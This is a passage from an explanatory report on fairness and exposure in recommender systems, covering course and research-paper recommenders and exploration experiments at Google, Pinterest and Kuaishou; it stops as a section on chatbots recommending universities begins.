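With this training, BPR's coverage of the courses rose from about 5% to 8%, and NeuMF's rose from about 55% to 96%. BPR's equal-opportunity score rose from 0.01 to 0.06 and NeuMF's from 0.05 to 0.15, so both were still far from equal opportunity. BPR still left about 28,000 courses off every list. A simpler method, which re-ranks BPR's finished lists, covered 12% of the courses but scored lower on both definitions of equal treatment.

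The effect on accuracy is unclear. The shorter paper reports that the course lists became more accurate, while the longer one reports a loss of accuracy on the full test data. In the longer paper, the loss was small on a test set where every course had the same number of ratings. The researchers prefer this test set because models score higher on the full data when they suggest popular courses.

NeuMF originally showed little bias when it compared rated courses with unrated ones. The remedy made it 10 to 18 percentage points worse at these comparisons, whatever the popularity of the two courses. Boratto and colleagues therefore advise using the remedy only when the original bias is considerable. But NeuMF also gained the most coverage, so a platform that followed this advice might leave thousands of courses unseen.

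### Unequal opportunities for learners

Recommendations can also be unfair to learners, if some get suitable, affordable courses and others don't. Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2020), in *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations*, rated each learner's list of ten on seven properties:

- familiar subjects
- recent updates
- a mix of difficulty levels
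- a variety of formats, such as video and text
- high ratings
- small classes
- low fees

They combined these into a score for how well each learner's list met the platform's goals, then used the Gini index to measure how equal the scores were across 43,021 COCO learners. Of ten recommenders, one that gave everyone the most popular courses had the lowest equality, at 0.80, and one that also used course categories had the highest, at 0.97. Most recommenders scored well on ratings, recent updates and class size. Scores for familiarity, fees, difficulty levels and formats were lower and varied more.

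Their remedy builds each list one course at a time, balancing predicted interest against the seven properties. It made the scores more equal and improved familiarity, variety and affordability, although course ratings sometimes fell. How much accuracy fell depended on the recommender. When many courses have nearly the same predicted score, even a small weight on the seven properties can reorder the whole list.

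The paper shows one learner's list before and after re-ranking. Five of the ten courses stayed, and the average fee fell from 153 to 59. First place went to a free beginners' course with 414,169 learners, about three times as many as any course on the original list. This may help a learner with little money, but it gives the most valuable place to a course that hardly needs more exposure, so fairness to learners and fairness to teachers can require different lists.

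The seven measures are also rough. A mathematics course may not need recent updates, and someone changing careers may not want familiar subjects. As printed, the formulas for updates, ratings, class size and fees are reversed, so an expensive course would score as affordable. The lower fees in the example suggest that this error is in the paper rather than in the experiment.

*FaiREO* (Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis, 2021) presents a method for recommending each course to groups of students in fair proportions, so that, for example, a system doesn't keep programming courses from women. By default, if women make up 40% of students, they should receive 40% of the recommendations for each course. On data from the University of Minnesota, the method made recommendations considerably fairer but somewhat reduced their quality. It sets no minimum for how often a course is recommended, so a course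 can be shared fairly between groups and still reach very few students.

All these studies used stored or artificial data, not live trials. They show how recommendation lists would change, but not whether learners would take the newly recommended courses, finish them or find better jobs. They also can't show whether an under-represented teacher would gain enough ratings to do well without further help.

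### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the general mechanism but doesn't repeat the measurements by continent. *PBiLoss* (2025) reports that popularity bias is particularly acute in recommenders that treat users and items as a connected network. These systems pass information along the connections, and popular items have the most connections. The finding isn't specific to courses, but it suggests that adopting newer models won't be enough to remove the bias.

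*When Popularity Fails* (2026) finds that most items in a typical catalogue still get little exposure. It adds that methods designed to show more of these items don't explicitly consider which groups of providers benefit. A course platform would therefore need to check separately how many courses it shows and what share of exposure each region gets.

The closest recent study of online courses, *Bias in MOOC Completion Prediction* (Cock, Lallé and colleagues, 2026), concerns predictions of who will finish. It describes earlier models that were accurate overall but biased against African learners. Those models treated all African learners as one group, so Cock and colleagues examined differences between countries and economic circumstances. The study covers learners, not teachers, so it doesn't confirm that recommenders neglect African courses, but it does give platforms another reason to examine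 differences within continents.

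## A research-paper recommender: what it costs users to include every paper

Giving each continent a share of the recommendations can still leave individual courses off every list. A stricter rule guarantees every item some exposure. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) studied how much such a rule worsens users' recommendations. They built a prototype recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journal review.

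When the prototype gave each user only the best match, on average more than 47% of the papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to anyone. There were as many users as papers, so the system could have recommended every paper to someone.

One-item lists leave out many papers even when the papers are chosen at random. If n users each got a random paper from a catalogue of n, the expected share left out (the even-exposure baseline) would be (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for any large n. The prototype left out only about ten percentage points more than that. A recommender can include every paper if it chooses all the lists together instead of one at a time, but some users will then get a worse match.

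### A guarantee for the worst-off paper

Suppose two readers both value paper A at 0.9, but the first values paper B at 0.6 and the second at 0.3. If the recommender shows each reader only their best match, the total value is 1.8 and nobody sees B. Showing B instead of A to the first reader lowers the total by 0.3, and showing it to the second lowers the total by 0.6.

Greenwood and colleagues let the system choose at random, with probabilities it sets for each user. If w_ij is the value of paper j to user i, and ρ_ij is the probability that the system recommends it, the outcomes are

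user i: U_i = Σ_j ρ_ij w_ij / max_j w_ij

paper j: I_j = Σ_i ρ_ij w_ij / Σ_i w_ij.

A user's outcome is the expected value of the recommendation divided by the value of that user's best match. A paper's outcome is the value it provides to users divided by the value it would provide if every user saw it. A paper therefore gains more from being shown to an interested reader than to an uninterested one.

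The researchers first calculate I*, the best outcome that the worst-off paper could have. The system then maximizes the worst-off user's outcome while guaranteeing every paper at least γ × I*. The guarantee ranges from none at γ = 0 to the strongest possible at γ = 1. The "price of fairness" is the fraction of the worst-off user's outcome lost when γ goes from 0 to 1.

In the two-reader example, I* is 4/7, or 57%, and the solutions are as follows.

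| γ | Chance that the first reader gets B | Chance that the second reader gets B | B's outcome | Worst-off reader's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 17% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 31% | 51% | 79% |
| 1 | 86% | 0% | 57% | 71% |

At first both readers are recommended B, the second half as often as the first because each recommendation of B lowers that reader's outcome twice as much. Above a γ of about 0.92, the guarantee for A also starts to limit the recommendations. There are then too few to give any of B's to the second reader, who values B less, so B's recommendations all gradually shift to the first reader. From that point, the worst-off reader's outcome falls about four times as fast as γ rises.

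When the item-fairness requirement is at full strength, the first reader takes the whole loss because they like B more. Greenwood and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that item fairness puts the burden on users with flexible tastes, and so gives them a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are.

Protecting the worst-off reader can also lower the total. At a γ of 0.5, sharing B between the readers lowers it by 0.21, whereas showing B only to the first reader would lower it by 0.13.

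### When the guarantee is nearly free

If the second reader preferred B to A, the best matches would include both papers, and the guarantee wouldn't make either reader's recommendations worse. Greenwood and colleagues proved more generally that when two groups of users rank any number of papers in exactly opposite orders, the price of fairness is lowest if the groups are equal in size and rises as their sizes become more unequal.

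The smallest possible loss to users isn't necessarily zero. Suppose one group values three papers at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other values them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the groups are the same size, the loss is 21%, because the middle paper is nobody's favourite but still has to be recommended to someone. If one group makes up 99% of the users, the loss is 42%. Varied tastes therefore keep the loss from the guarantee small only if nearly every paper is close to the top of somebody's ranking.

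For this reason, Greenwood and colleagues advise applying a guarantee to all users together rather than separately within groups of similar users. A paper on an obscure topic may have no keen readers in one group but several in another.

The proof assumes that each user gets one recommendation and that the system knows everyone's tastes. Real systems know little about new users, and including every paper turns out to hurt users more when the lists are longer.

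### Why new readers can bear most of the cost

Greenwood and colleagues also proved a result about new readers. These readers have the same mix of tastes as the two known groups, but the system doesn't know any individual's tastes, so it estimates the value of a paper to each new reader as the average of its values to the two groups.

Suppose one known group values three papers at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other values them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The estimates for a new reader are the averages, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Without a guarantee, the system can show new readers the first and third papers half the time each, which gives them an expected value of 0.5, although their best match is worth 0.9. The theorem shows that, without a guarantee, the system can always keep the loss from poor estimates to half or less.

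With a guarantee, somebody has to get the middle paper. A reader who gets it instead of a favourite loses 78% of the value, whether the reader is known or new. But the system estimates that a new reader loses only 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2, so it gives the paper to new readers where possible.

Under the strongest guarantee, poor estimates can cause a loss arbitrarily close to 100% for some sets of values. If each known group makes up more than 1/n of the users, new readers never get their favourite paper. Designing the system to protect the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same poor estimates to identify that user.

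### What the prototype measured

Greenwood and colleagues estimated the reading tastes of 178,260 authors from the 139,308 computer science papers they had written before 2020. The catalogue to recommend from was 14,307 papers that appeared on arXiv in 2020. Software turned each abstract into an embedding that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A new paper's value to an author was its similarity to the closest match among that author's earlier papers.

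Using the closest match instead of an average helps people with several interests. If a researcher has worked in two fields, a paper in either one can score highly. Averaging would hide the match, as it probably did for Cal Poly's interdisciplinary program.

The researchers checked the scores against later citations. On average, papers that an author later cited had ranked higher than 77% of the catalogue for that author, while the other papers averaged the 50th percentile. The scores therefore contain information about what authors find useful, although citation is a narrow test because authors read many papers they don't cite.

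To measure the trade-off, the researchers drew 200 papers and 500 authors at random, solved the problem for 50 values of γ, and repeated this ten times. Up to a γ of about 0.9, the worst-off user lost fairly little from the guarantee. Beyond that, the loss rose steeply, as in the two-reader example. The loss was also larger when all the authors came from a group with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

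The sample had 2.5 authors per paper, which leaves some room to find each paper a suitable reader. The full pool had 20,512 authors and 14,307 papers, or 1.4 authors per paper, so guaranteeing every paper a recommendation might worsen users' recommendations more there.

In a separate test, the prototype treated a random 10% of the authors as new users with no data. The worst-off user did badly, but on average the guarantee didn't increase the loss from poor estimates. The gap in results between good and poor estimates was smaller under a strong guarantee, but mainly because results got worse for users whose tastes the system knew, while the new users' results were already poor and had little room to fall.

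The result also depends on how one measures fairness. In the paper's preprint, Greenwood and colleagues tried two other measures, one that takes everyone's outcome into account and one that adds up the three worst. The loss from poor estimates did increase under both measures when the guarantee was close to its maximum. These tests were small, with 20 papers and 40 authors each, but they give services another reason to avoid the strongest guarantees.

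### Longer lists cost more

Most recommenders show more than one item at a time, and Greenwood and colleagues left longer lists to future work. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and simulated data. With one item per list, guaranteeing exposure for every item barely reduced the average value of users' lists. With ten, the strongest guarantee reduced it by 15 to 25%.

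They give two reasons. If many users want the same few items, those who get something else are worse off. Each place added to the list must also go to a less relevant item than the one before, so the losses add up.

The strongest guarantee also becomes far stricter as lists get longer. The Amazon data had 10,000 users and 10,000 products, so every product must appear exactly once if each list has one place, and exactly ten times if each list has ten. The 15 to 25% loss therefore comes from giving items almost perfectly equal exposure, not from showing every item at least once.

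The one-place result may also be too favourable. MovieLens had 943 users and 1,680 films, so if the experiment used all the data, there were too few places to show every film. The guaranteed minimum was then zero appearances, which can be met without making anyone's recommendations worse.

Weaker guarantees lower the quality of users' lists much less. In a test with 500 users and 500 products, Seputis and colleagues set the guarantee at half its maximum, so that each product appeared on at least five users' ten-item lists. Users' lists scored about 0.95, apparently on a scale where 1 is the value of their ten best matches.

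Retail research has found a similar pattern. *Assortment Optimization under the Multinomial Logit Model with Covering Constraints* (2024) calculated how much revenue a shop would lose if it had to display a minimum number of products from each category. The loss was small in most cases but reached 10.16% in the worst, which involved televisions. The loss grew faster and faster as the minimum rose.

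Seputis and colleagues also found that moderate guarantees could increase simulated sales, partly by moving shoppers away from products that were about to sell out. A paper recommender wouldn't get this benefit, since any number of people can read the same paper.

Position also matters on longer lists, and neither experiment took it into account. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they run on the social network Bluesky. The feed shows people posts about research papers from accounts they follow, and more than 1,000 people use it each day. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never got higher than fifth. A guarantee based only on how often papers appear could therefore do little for neglected ones.

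### Finding the best lists

A system that guarantees exposure has to choose everyone's lists together, which can take a lot of computing. Koutsopoulos and Halkidi (2021), in *Optimization of Multi-Stakeholder Recommender Systems for Diversity and Coverage*, showed that one version of the problem is easy. In that version, each provider, such as a film company, has an agreed number of appearances for its items. The system must meet every agreement exactly, fill every user's list, and keep the total predicted rating as high as possible.

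This is a linear program, meaning the total rating and all the conditions are simple sums. The best solution to a linear program may contain fractions, and a system can't put half a film on a list. Here, however, each possible recommendation counts towards only two conditions, one for the user's list length and one for the provider's total. Koutsopoulos and Halkidi proved that a program with this structure has a best solution in whole numbers, so standard software can find it exactly.

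The solution may recommend the same film to the same user twice. The duplicates are replaced afterwards, which can make the lists slightly worse than the best possible. A simpler remedy would be to limit each film to one appearance per user within the program, because this limit doesn't introduce fractions.

A minimum for a provider's total exposure, like one for a continent's share, doesn't ensure that each item is recommended, but the same method works if each item has its own minimum. In the two-reader example, the method would recommend B to the first reader, for a total of 1.5, the highest possible when both papers are recommended.

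Koutsopoulos and Halkidi also wanted each provider's films to reach people with different tastes. This condition depends on pairs of users and makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In their MovieLens experiment, it lowered ratings more than the agreed appearances did.

However, the experiment can't show what users lose when coverage increases, because its printed settings are impossible to meet. They require each of 9,125 films to appear on the lists of 3% of the 671 users on average, or about 184,000 appearances in total. If each user had a list of ten films, there would be only 6,710 places.

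FairRec, a method from Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, is fast but doesn't always find the best lists. With m users, n items and lists of K, it sets the minimum number of appearances at

⌊α × m × K / n⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the platform chooses an α between 0 and 1. FairRec makes that many copies of each item. Users take turns to get their favourite among the remaining copies, never the same item twice. When the copies run out, users fill the rest of their lists with whatever they like best.

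Every item is certain to appear at least once, and at full strength at least n − K items reach the minimum. Users are also guaranteed not to prefer another user's list to their own once the best item is removed from that other list.

In the two-reader example, FairRec makes one copy of each paper, and whoever goes first gets A. The total is 1.5 if the second reader gets A and the first gets B, but only 1.2 if the first reader gets A. The order is arbitrary, so how much the readers lose depends partly on luck.

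Biswas and colleagues tested FairRec on data about shops and restaurants from Google's local listings, with 11,172 customers and 855 businesses. One ordinary recommender gave the less visible half of the businesses only 5% of the exposure. FairRec gave almost every business the minimum exposure, with very little loss of predicted relevance for customers. The loss may look small because the predicted scores differed little between businesses.

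The researchers compare the guarantee to a minimum wage, which raises the lowest incomes without making everyone's income equal. The comparison fits only when α is much lower than full strength. At full strength, with lists of 20, each business was guaranteed 261 appearances. Together these take up 223,155 of the 223,440 places, which makes exposure practically equal.

### Whether the guarantee forces irrelevant papers on readers

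The main objection to these guarantees is that readers use a recommender to find useful papers, not to give every author an audience. Readers who keep getting irrelevant papers may stop using it. The guarantees also cover papers that are badly argued or wrong, which the prototype can't identify because it only compares the words in abstracts.

The measured effect on users answers part of this objection, since they lost fairly little until the guarantee was close to its maximum. A guarantee requires the system to find some reader for a paper, not to show it to everybody, and when tastes vary there is often someone who wants it. Rampisela distinguishes fairness based on exposure alone from fairness that also counts whether an item reached people who would find it relevant. Greenwood and colleagues' measure also counts relevance, so it discourages the system from meeting the guarantee with uninterested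 readers.

Readers may also benefit. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) defends minimum exposure for political posts partly because audiences need competing ideas to choose from. Researchers have a similar interest in seeing work from outside the best-known groups, though a paper on a narrow technical question contributes less to public debate than a political argument.

How much authors gain from wider exposure is less clear. Greenwood and Garg cite an experiment in which leading science communicators posted about papers on Twitter. People downloaded those papers about three times as often, but three years later the increase in citations was not statistically significant.

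Some users can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that promoting unfamiliar items equally strongly to everyone can burden some users more than others. Alves (2025), in *Making Recommendations Fairer*, a blog post for the recommendation company Recombee, reports a similar pattern for a method that guarantees exposure to groups of items. Accuracy fell modestly overall, but often not at all for very active users, probably because they already chose less popular items. Less active users would then have borne more of the loss.

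Some newer methods try to correct exposure where doing so harms users least. *FARE* (2026), which concerns financial content, does this by adjusting its corrections according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. The theorem about new readers is a reason for caution, because a small estimated loss may only mean that the system has little data about the person.

The objection is therefore strong against equal exposure on long lists, but much weaker against a low minimum. A paper service could start by showing each paper once or twice, to the readers most interested in it, and exempt new users until it has enough data on their tastes. Nobody has tested this combination with real readers, and the measurements here cover only immediate losses to users, so they leave out any later gains.

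## A short-video platform that reserved slots for little-seen videos

Unlike the tests with research papers, an experiment on a live service can show whether wider exposure benefits users later. In 2024, researchers at Google published two such experiments, run on a short-video platform with billions of users.

In the first experiment, the researchers reserved some places in viewers' feeds for new and little-seen videos. This is a form of exploration, which means showing items the system has little data on in order to collect more. The number of videos that later found an audience rose by roughly half, and by more at the lowest threshold for what counted as an audience. In the second experiment, the researchers cut the number of videos the system could offer each viewer, and fewer viewers had a satisfying day on the platform.

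### Why an ordinary A/B test can't measure coverage

Online services usually evaluate a change with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, change the recommendations for one group, and compare the results. This works well for watch time because each viewer's watch time belongs to only one group.

Both groups are shown videos from the same pool. Suppose the reserved slots bring a cookery video its first 100 likes, all from the treatment group. The system learns from those likes and starts recommending the video to the control group too. The video now counts as a success in both groups, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the slots.

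A small test also gives each new video too little exposure. If the slots would show each new video 200 times after a full launch, a test on 5% of users would show each one only ten times, which may be too few to change anything.

The Google researchers therefore split both the users and the videos into treatment and control groups, and showed users only the videos in their own group. They kept the two splits in proportion, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the videos and each video got as much help as it would after a full launch. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group, since one successful video can draw attention to the others.

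This design has drawbacks. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system for promoting new content on Pinterest, an image-sharing service with over half a billion users. They considered splitting the catalogue but decided against it for three reasons. Pinterest has several catalogues and three main places where it recommends things, so a consistent split would be too expensive. Users who see 5% of the catalogue don't behave like users who see all of it. A smaller catalogue also makes the service worse, so Pinterest could run fewer experiments at once.

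Gudmundsson and colleagues used ordinary A/B tests and counted positive reactions to content on which the system still had little data. Some of the effect can leak into the control group, which would make an improvement look smaller than it is. They found little leakage in practice, partly because they stopped counting an item once it had succeeded.

### Counting videos after the help ends

Observed coverage would be a poor way to judge reserved slots, because the slots would raise coverage even if every viewer skipped the videos in them.

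The Google researchers used a stricter measure, the discoverable corpus, which is the number of videos that receive more than a certain number of positive interactions within a set period after exploration ends. By then a video has lost its reserved slot and competes with all the others, so it is counted only if the system keeps recommending it and people respond well.

However, the measure doesn't count any video with fewer than 100 interactions. A guide to repairing one model of accordion might delight all 60 people who need it and still not be counted.

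The control group's feeds came entirely from the usual recommender. The treatment group's feeds had slots for videos that were either recent or had few positive interactions. To fill these slots, the system picked candidates similar to what the viewer had watched before, and the usual model ranked them. The number of videos that passed each threshold changed as follows.

| Positive interactions | Time allowed | Change with reserved slots |
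|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gains stayed at about 50% as the threshold rose from 10,000 interactions to 10 million. This suggests that the usual recommender had been missing future hits as well as videos with modest appeal, because the gains should have shrunk at higher thresholds if the slots had mostly helped mediocre videos.

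The difference between the groups at the two lowest thresholds also grew during the experiment. The researchers found that creators in the treatment group were producing more videos that passed the thresholds. Early success may have encouraged them to post more, an effect that a test on stored data could not have shown.

The researchers tested their own company's platform and published percentages without counts, so the extra 53.8% at 10 million interactions could be a handful of videos or several hundred. The percentages also don't show how many videos remained unseen. If 1% of new videos used to pass 100 interactions, an increase of 119.4% would bring that to 2.2%, and almost 98% would still fall short. Later reports from Google, Pinterest and Kuaishou have the same weaknesses, since the companies evaluate themselves and give mostly relative figures.

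### What happened when viewers had fewer videos to choose from

Having a larger number of discoverable videos is good for creators, but viewers may not need them if there is already plenty to watch. The second experiment tested this by making the catalogue smaller. It ran for four weeks, with 5% of the platform's traffic in each group. For the treatment group, the system removed a random share of the videos before ranking the rest.

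Each viewer lost a fixed set of videos for the whole four weeks, but the set differed between viewers, so no video disappeared for everybody. The system replaced the removed candidates with others, so the ranking model had as many videos to choose from as before, and any harm had to come from the smaller catalogue.

The outcome was the number of people each day who had a satisfying interaction on the platform, as predicted by a model based on satisfaction surveys. This number fell significantly for cuts of different sizes. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the size of the cut.

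The researchers infer that a larger discoverable corpus would satisfy more viewers. This doesn't follow from the second experiment alone, because randomly removing videos takes away some of each viewer's favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that viewers have so far done without. The inference also depends on the first experiment, in which the newly discovered videos did about as well as the others. The researchers warn that the proportional relationship may hold only within a certain range, and that further growth may eventually bring no benefit.

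At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues tested the value of new content differently. They limited one group of users to content that existed before the experiment began, while the other group also saw new content. They randomly removed as much content from the second group's catalogue as was added, so the two catalogues were the same size and differed only in freshness.

Users with access to new content had more successful sessions, by Pinterest's own definition. This advantage was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger in other countries. Other figures in the paper imply that the North American advantage grew from about 2.8% to about 3.5%.

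For shopping sessions the advantage was 18.5%, probably because old listings quickly lose value as fashions and stock change. Some of the benefit would therefore exist no matter how well Pinterest chose which new items to show.

Pinterest stops treating a new item as unknown once it gets enough positive reactions. The number of new items that reached this point within 28 days rose by 41% in a year. The number of successful content providers, those whose share of all engagement exceeded a set level, rose by 99%. Since the shares always add up to 100%, this suggests that attention had spread to more providers. Neither comparison had a control group, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

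### Favouring what the system is unsure about

A drawback of reserved slots is that they treat every new video as equally worth exploring. The Google researchers also developed a ranking method called a neural linear bandit, which estimates how uncertain its prediction is for each video. A neural network summarises a viewer and a video as 128 numbers and predicts whether the viewer will finish the video. The uncertainty is high when the training data contained few similar pairs of viewer and video. The system ranks videos by random scores, each drawn from a range around the video's prediction. The range is wider when the uncertainty is higher.

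Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that a viewer finishes a well-known video, give or take one percentage point, and a 55% chance for a new one, give or take ten. If these margins are standard deviations of normal distributions, the new video gets the higher score 31% of the time. If more data confirms the 55% and narrows the margin to two points, it gets the higher score only about 1% of the time. The system therefore explores a video less as its prediction becomes more certain.

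Pinterest also uses a simpler rule, which adds a bonus to an item's score:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × times shown).

If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to half its initial value after 300 showings and to a tenth after 9,900. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that a version of the neural linear bandit did better than this rule, but they kept the rule in some places because it is easier to run and understand.

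Where Pinterest suggests related images, two other changes helped more than either method. The simple bonus raised positive reactions to little-known content by 3.1%, and the bandit added 5.3%. Giving such content its own pool of candidates raised positive reactions by 16.9%, and improving the information the ranking model used raised them by 18.5%.

One of those improvements reduced the model's reliance on past reactions, which new items don't have. During training, the researchers randomly hid these reactions, which made the model rely more on the content itself. A model that evaluates new items more accurately needs less exploration, so users see fewer poor recommendations.

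Pinterest still doesn't explore every new item because it receives too many uploads. A separate model predicts which ones will do well, and only the most promising enter the pool. The model can draw on data such as merchants' sales, which helps new products from established sellers more than those from sellers with no record.

### Deciding how much help each video gets

Google has since changed how it allocates exploration. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that divides billions of showings among millions of new items. They argue that giving every item an equal share wastes many of these showings, because some items would succeed without help and others would fail even with it. Some of the remaining items might need only slightly more than an equal share to succeed.

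Their model predicts the chance that an item will become discoverable after a given number of showings. An item is discoverable if the main recommender later recommends it at least a set number of times, which is a weaker test than counting positive interactions.

In an invented example, a video can get at most 1,000 showings, and the system aims for an 80% chance of success. A video that would reach 80% after 300 showings gets 300. One that would reach only 50% after 1,000 gets all 1,000. One that would reach only 5% gets a number that depends on how well viewers have responded so far.

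Given one item that became discoverable and one that didn't, the model gives the first a higher chance of becoming discoverable 96% of the time. Google has put the system into use. Wang and colleagues report that it moved showings from popular items to less popular ones, but they don't say how many more items became discoverable.

The system aims for as many successes as possible, which is different from giving every creator a fair chance. A model that learns from past successes may underrate kinds of video that the platform has never promoted properly. Wang and colleagues guard against this by continuing to show some unpromising items and retraining the model. They also set a minimum number of showings, like the guarantee in the research-paper recommender, but don't publish it.

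Showing a video to the wrong people can also waste its chance of finding an audience. In a second paper, *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), the same team added a filter that withholds a new video from viewers who seem unlikely to enjoy it. The filter blocks the video if a viewer's predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far.

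The filter gets stricter as evidence about a video grows. If 40 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, the cut-off is about 30%, so the system would still show the video to someone with a predicted satisfaction of 35%. After 10,000 showings with the same average, the cut-off is 39%, and that person would no longer see it.

In a live test on short videos that split users and videos together, the filter reduced exploration showings by 20%, but the number of videos the main system could recommend rose by 10%. Viewers were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. Better targeting can therefore replace some of the extra exposure.

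*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used on Kwai, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou. For each new video, the system looks for the 200 users who suit it best. It is designed to please creators, so it gives more weight to likes and comments, which creators can see, than to watch time, which they can't.

The researchers had to limit how many videos the system could assign to each person. Without a limit, some users were matched with more than 10,000 videos and many with none. The researchers also had to predict who would open the app the next day, which raised the share of chosen users who did so from 49% to 82%.

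Kuaishou split users and creators together in its tests. With the first version, 11.7% more new videos reached 1,000 showings and 8.4% more reached 10,000, although Kuaishou already gave little-seen videos priority. Since the new system chose only 200 users per video, most of those showings must have come from the ordinary recommender. In a 21-day test of the final version, the number of creators posting each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher by the end. This supports Google's observation that exploration can change what creators do.

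### Random titles on a television home page

Television viewers are harder to experiment on because they browse with a remote control and expect to find something good near the top of the screen. Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, tested exploration on a streaming service with more than 100 million monthly users. They added a row of randomly chosen titles, called "Something Completely Different", far down the home page. Only about 10% of sessions reached that position, which normally accounted for about 1% of viewing.

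A second group of viewers got random titles mixed into their personal recommendations instead. Engagement rose by 0.28% with the separate row and fell by 0.13% when the titles were mixed in, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.062 and p = 0.431). Chen and Hegde take this as a sign that viewers accept random titles more readily in a separate row. The safer conclusion is that neither version did detectable harm.

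The clearer benefit came from reusing the data from the random row. If people who had watched film A also watched film B when the row offered it, the system suggested B to others who had watched A. Because the row had offered B at random, B's popularity had little effect on the link between the films. Adding these suggestions raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001). A platform may therefore benefit from exploration even when viewers hardly notice it.

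Viewing was also more evenly spread in the random row. Across the top 500 programmes in one week, the Gini index was 0.203 for the row and 0.494 for the home page as a whole. But the row drew only from a pool of high-quality titles that the service had already selected, so titles outside the pool could not appear there, and the index doesn't count them.

### Unfamiliar videos aren't always little-known

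YouTube has introduced a method to reduce a different bias, toward familiar channels. People tend to give higher ratings to channels they already know, so a model trained on those ratings keeps recommending the same channels. The method divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for equally familiar videos (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*).

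Suppose the average prediction is 0.80 for videos from channels a viewer watches often and 0.50 for videos from channels new to that viewer. The method divides each video's prediction by the average for its group. A video from a familiar channel with a prediction of 0.84 scores 0.84/0.80 = 1.05. A video from an unfamiliar channel with a prediction of 0.60 scores 0.60/0.50 = 1.20, so it ranks higher.

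In live tests, the share of watch time spent on content new to the viewer rose by 0.83 percentage points, and total watch time hardly changed. Exposure for emerging creators rose by only 0.03%. Both can happen because a video that is new to one viewer may already have millions of others. So a platform could give everyone more variety and still leave the same creators unseen.

Even these small effects are uncertain. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.08 to +0.10 for the 0.83-point increase, which can't be right, because the interval should contain the estimate. The intervals for the method's other three results don't contain their estimates either.

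### Whether the effects last

An intervention can have a lasting effect because the platform keeps applying it, or because the system has learned something that remains after the intervention ends. Google's discoverable corpus tests for this lasting learning in individual videos.

A 2026 simulation by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested the first. The researchers ran eight personalised recommenders on four datasets of films, music and product reviews. In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user picked one item from a list of 30 and rated it. The recommenders then retrained on the results, much as in the simulated retraining with film ratings.

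Without intervention, several recommenders, including some of the most accurate, covered less of the catalogue as the rounds went on. The researchers then added two methods that reorder the finished lists. One gives extra weight to less popular items, and the other matches the mix of popular and obscure items to each user's history.

On a MovieLens dataset with about 96 ratings per user, both methods kept popularity bias lower through all 50 rounds, but only when applied at high strength. On data from Epinions, a product review site, users averaged 35 ratings and the effect was sometimes very small. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that the methods can work in the long run if developers configure them well, and that services with sparse data may need other methods.

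The simulated users make this conclusion somewhat optimistic. They were equally likely to pick any item on the list and nearly always rated it highly, so an obscure item did as well as a famous one once it appeared, whereas real viewers might skip the obscure one. The researchers also reordered the lists in every round, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a service stopped reordering them.

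A field experiment on another short-video platform did examine what happens afterwards. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep, shown between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the randomly chosen users in the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

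Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. The recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterward. A temporary boost can therefore change recommendations after it ends, even in a direction the platform didn't intend. But these videos featured people who were already famous, so unknown creators might not keep their new audience as easily.

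## Language models that recommend universities

A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no catalogue of the universities it could recommend, whereas a short-video platform has a record of every video it could show. When a student asks where to study, the language model writes an answer based on patterns in its training text, and sometimes on web pages it looks up. To measure which universities it leaves out, an auditor has to supply a list of those it could have named.

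*Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports a survey of more than 5,000 US high school students by EAB, an education consultancy. The share using AI to research their options after high school rose from 26% in spring 2025 to 46% by the end of the year. Nearly half had discovered a college they didn't know about, and about one in five had ruled out a college because of something a chatbot told them.

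### How a university gets into an answer

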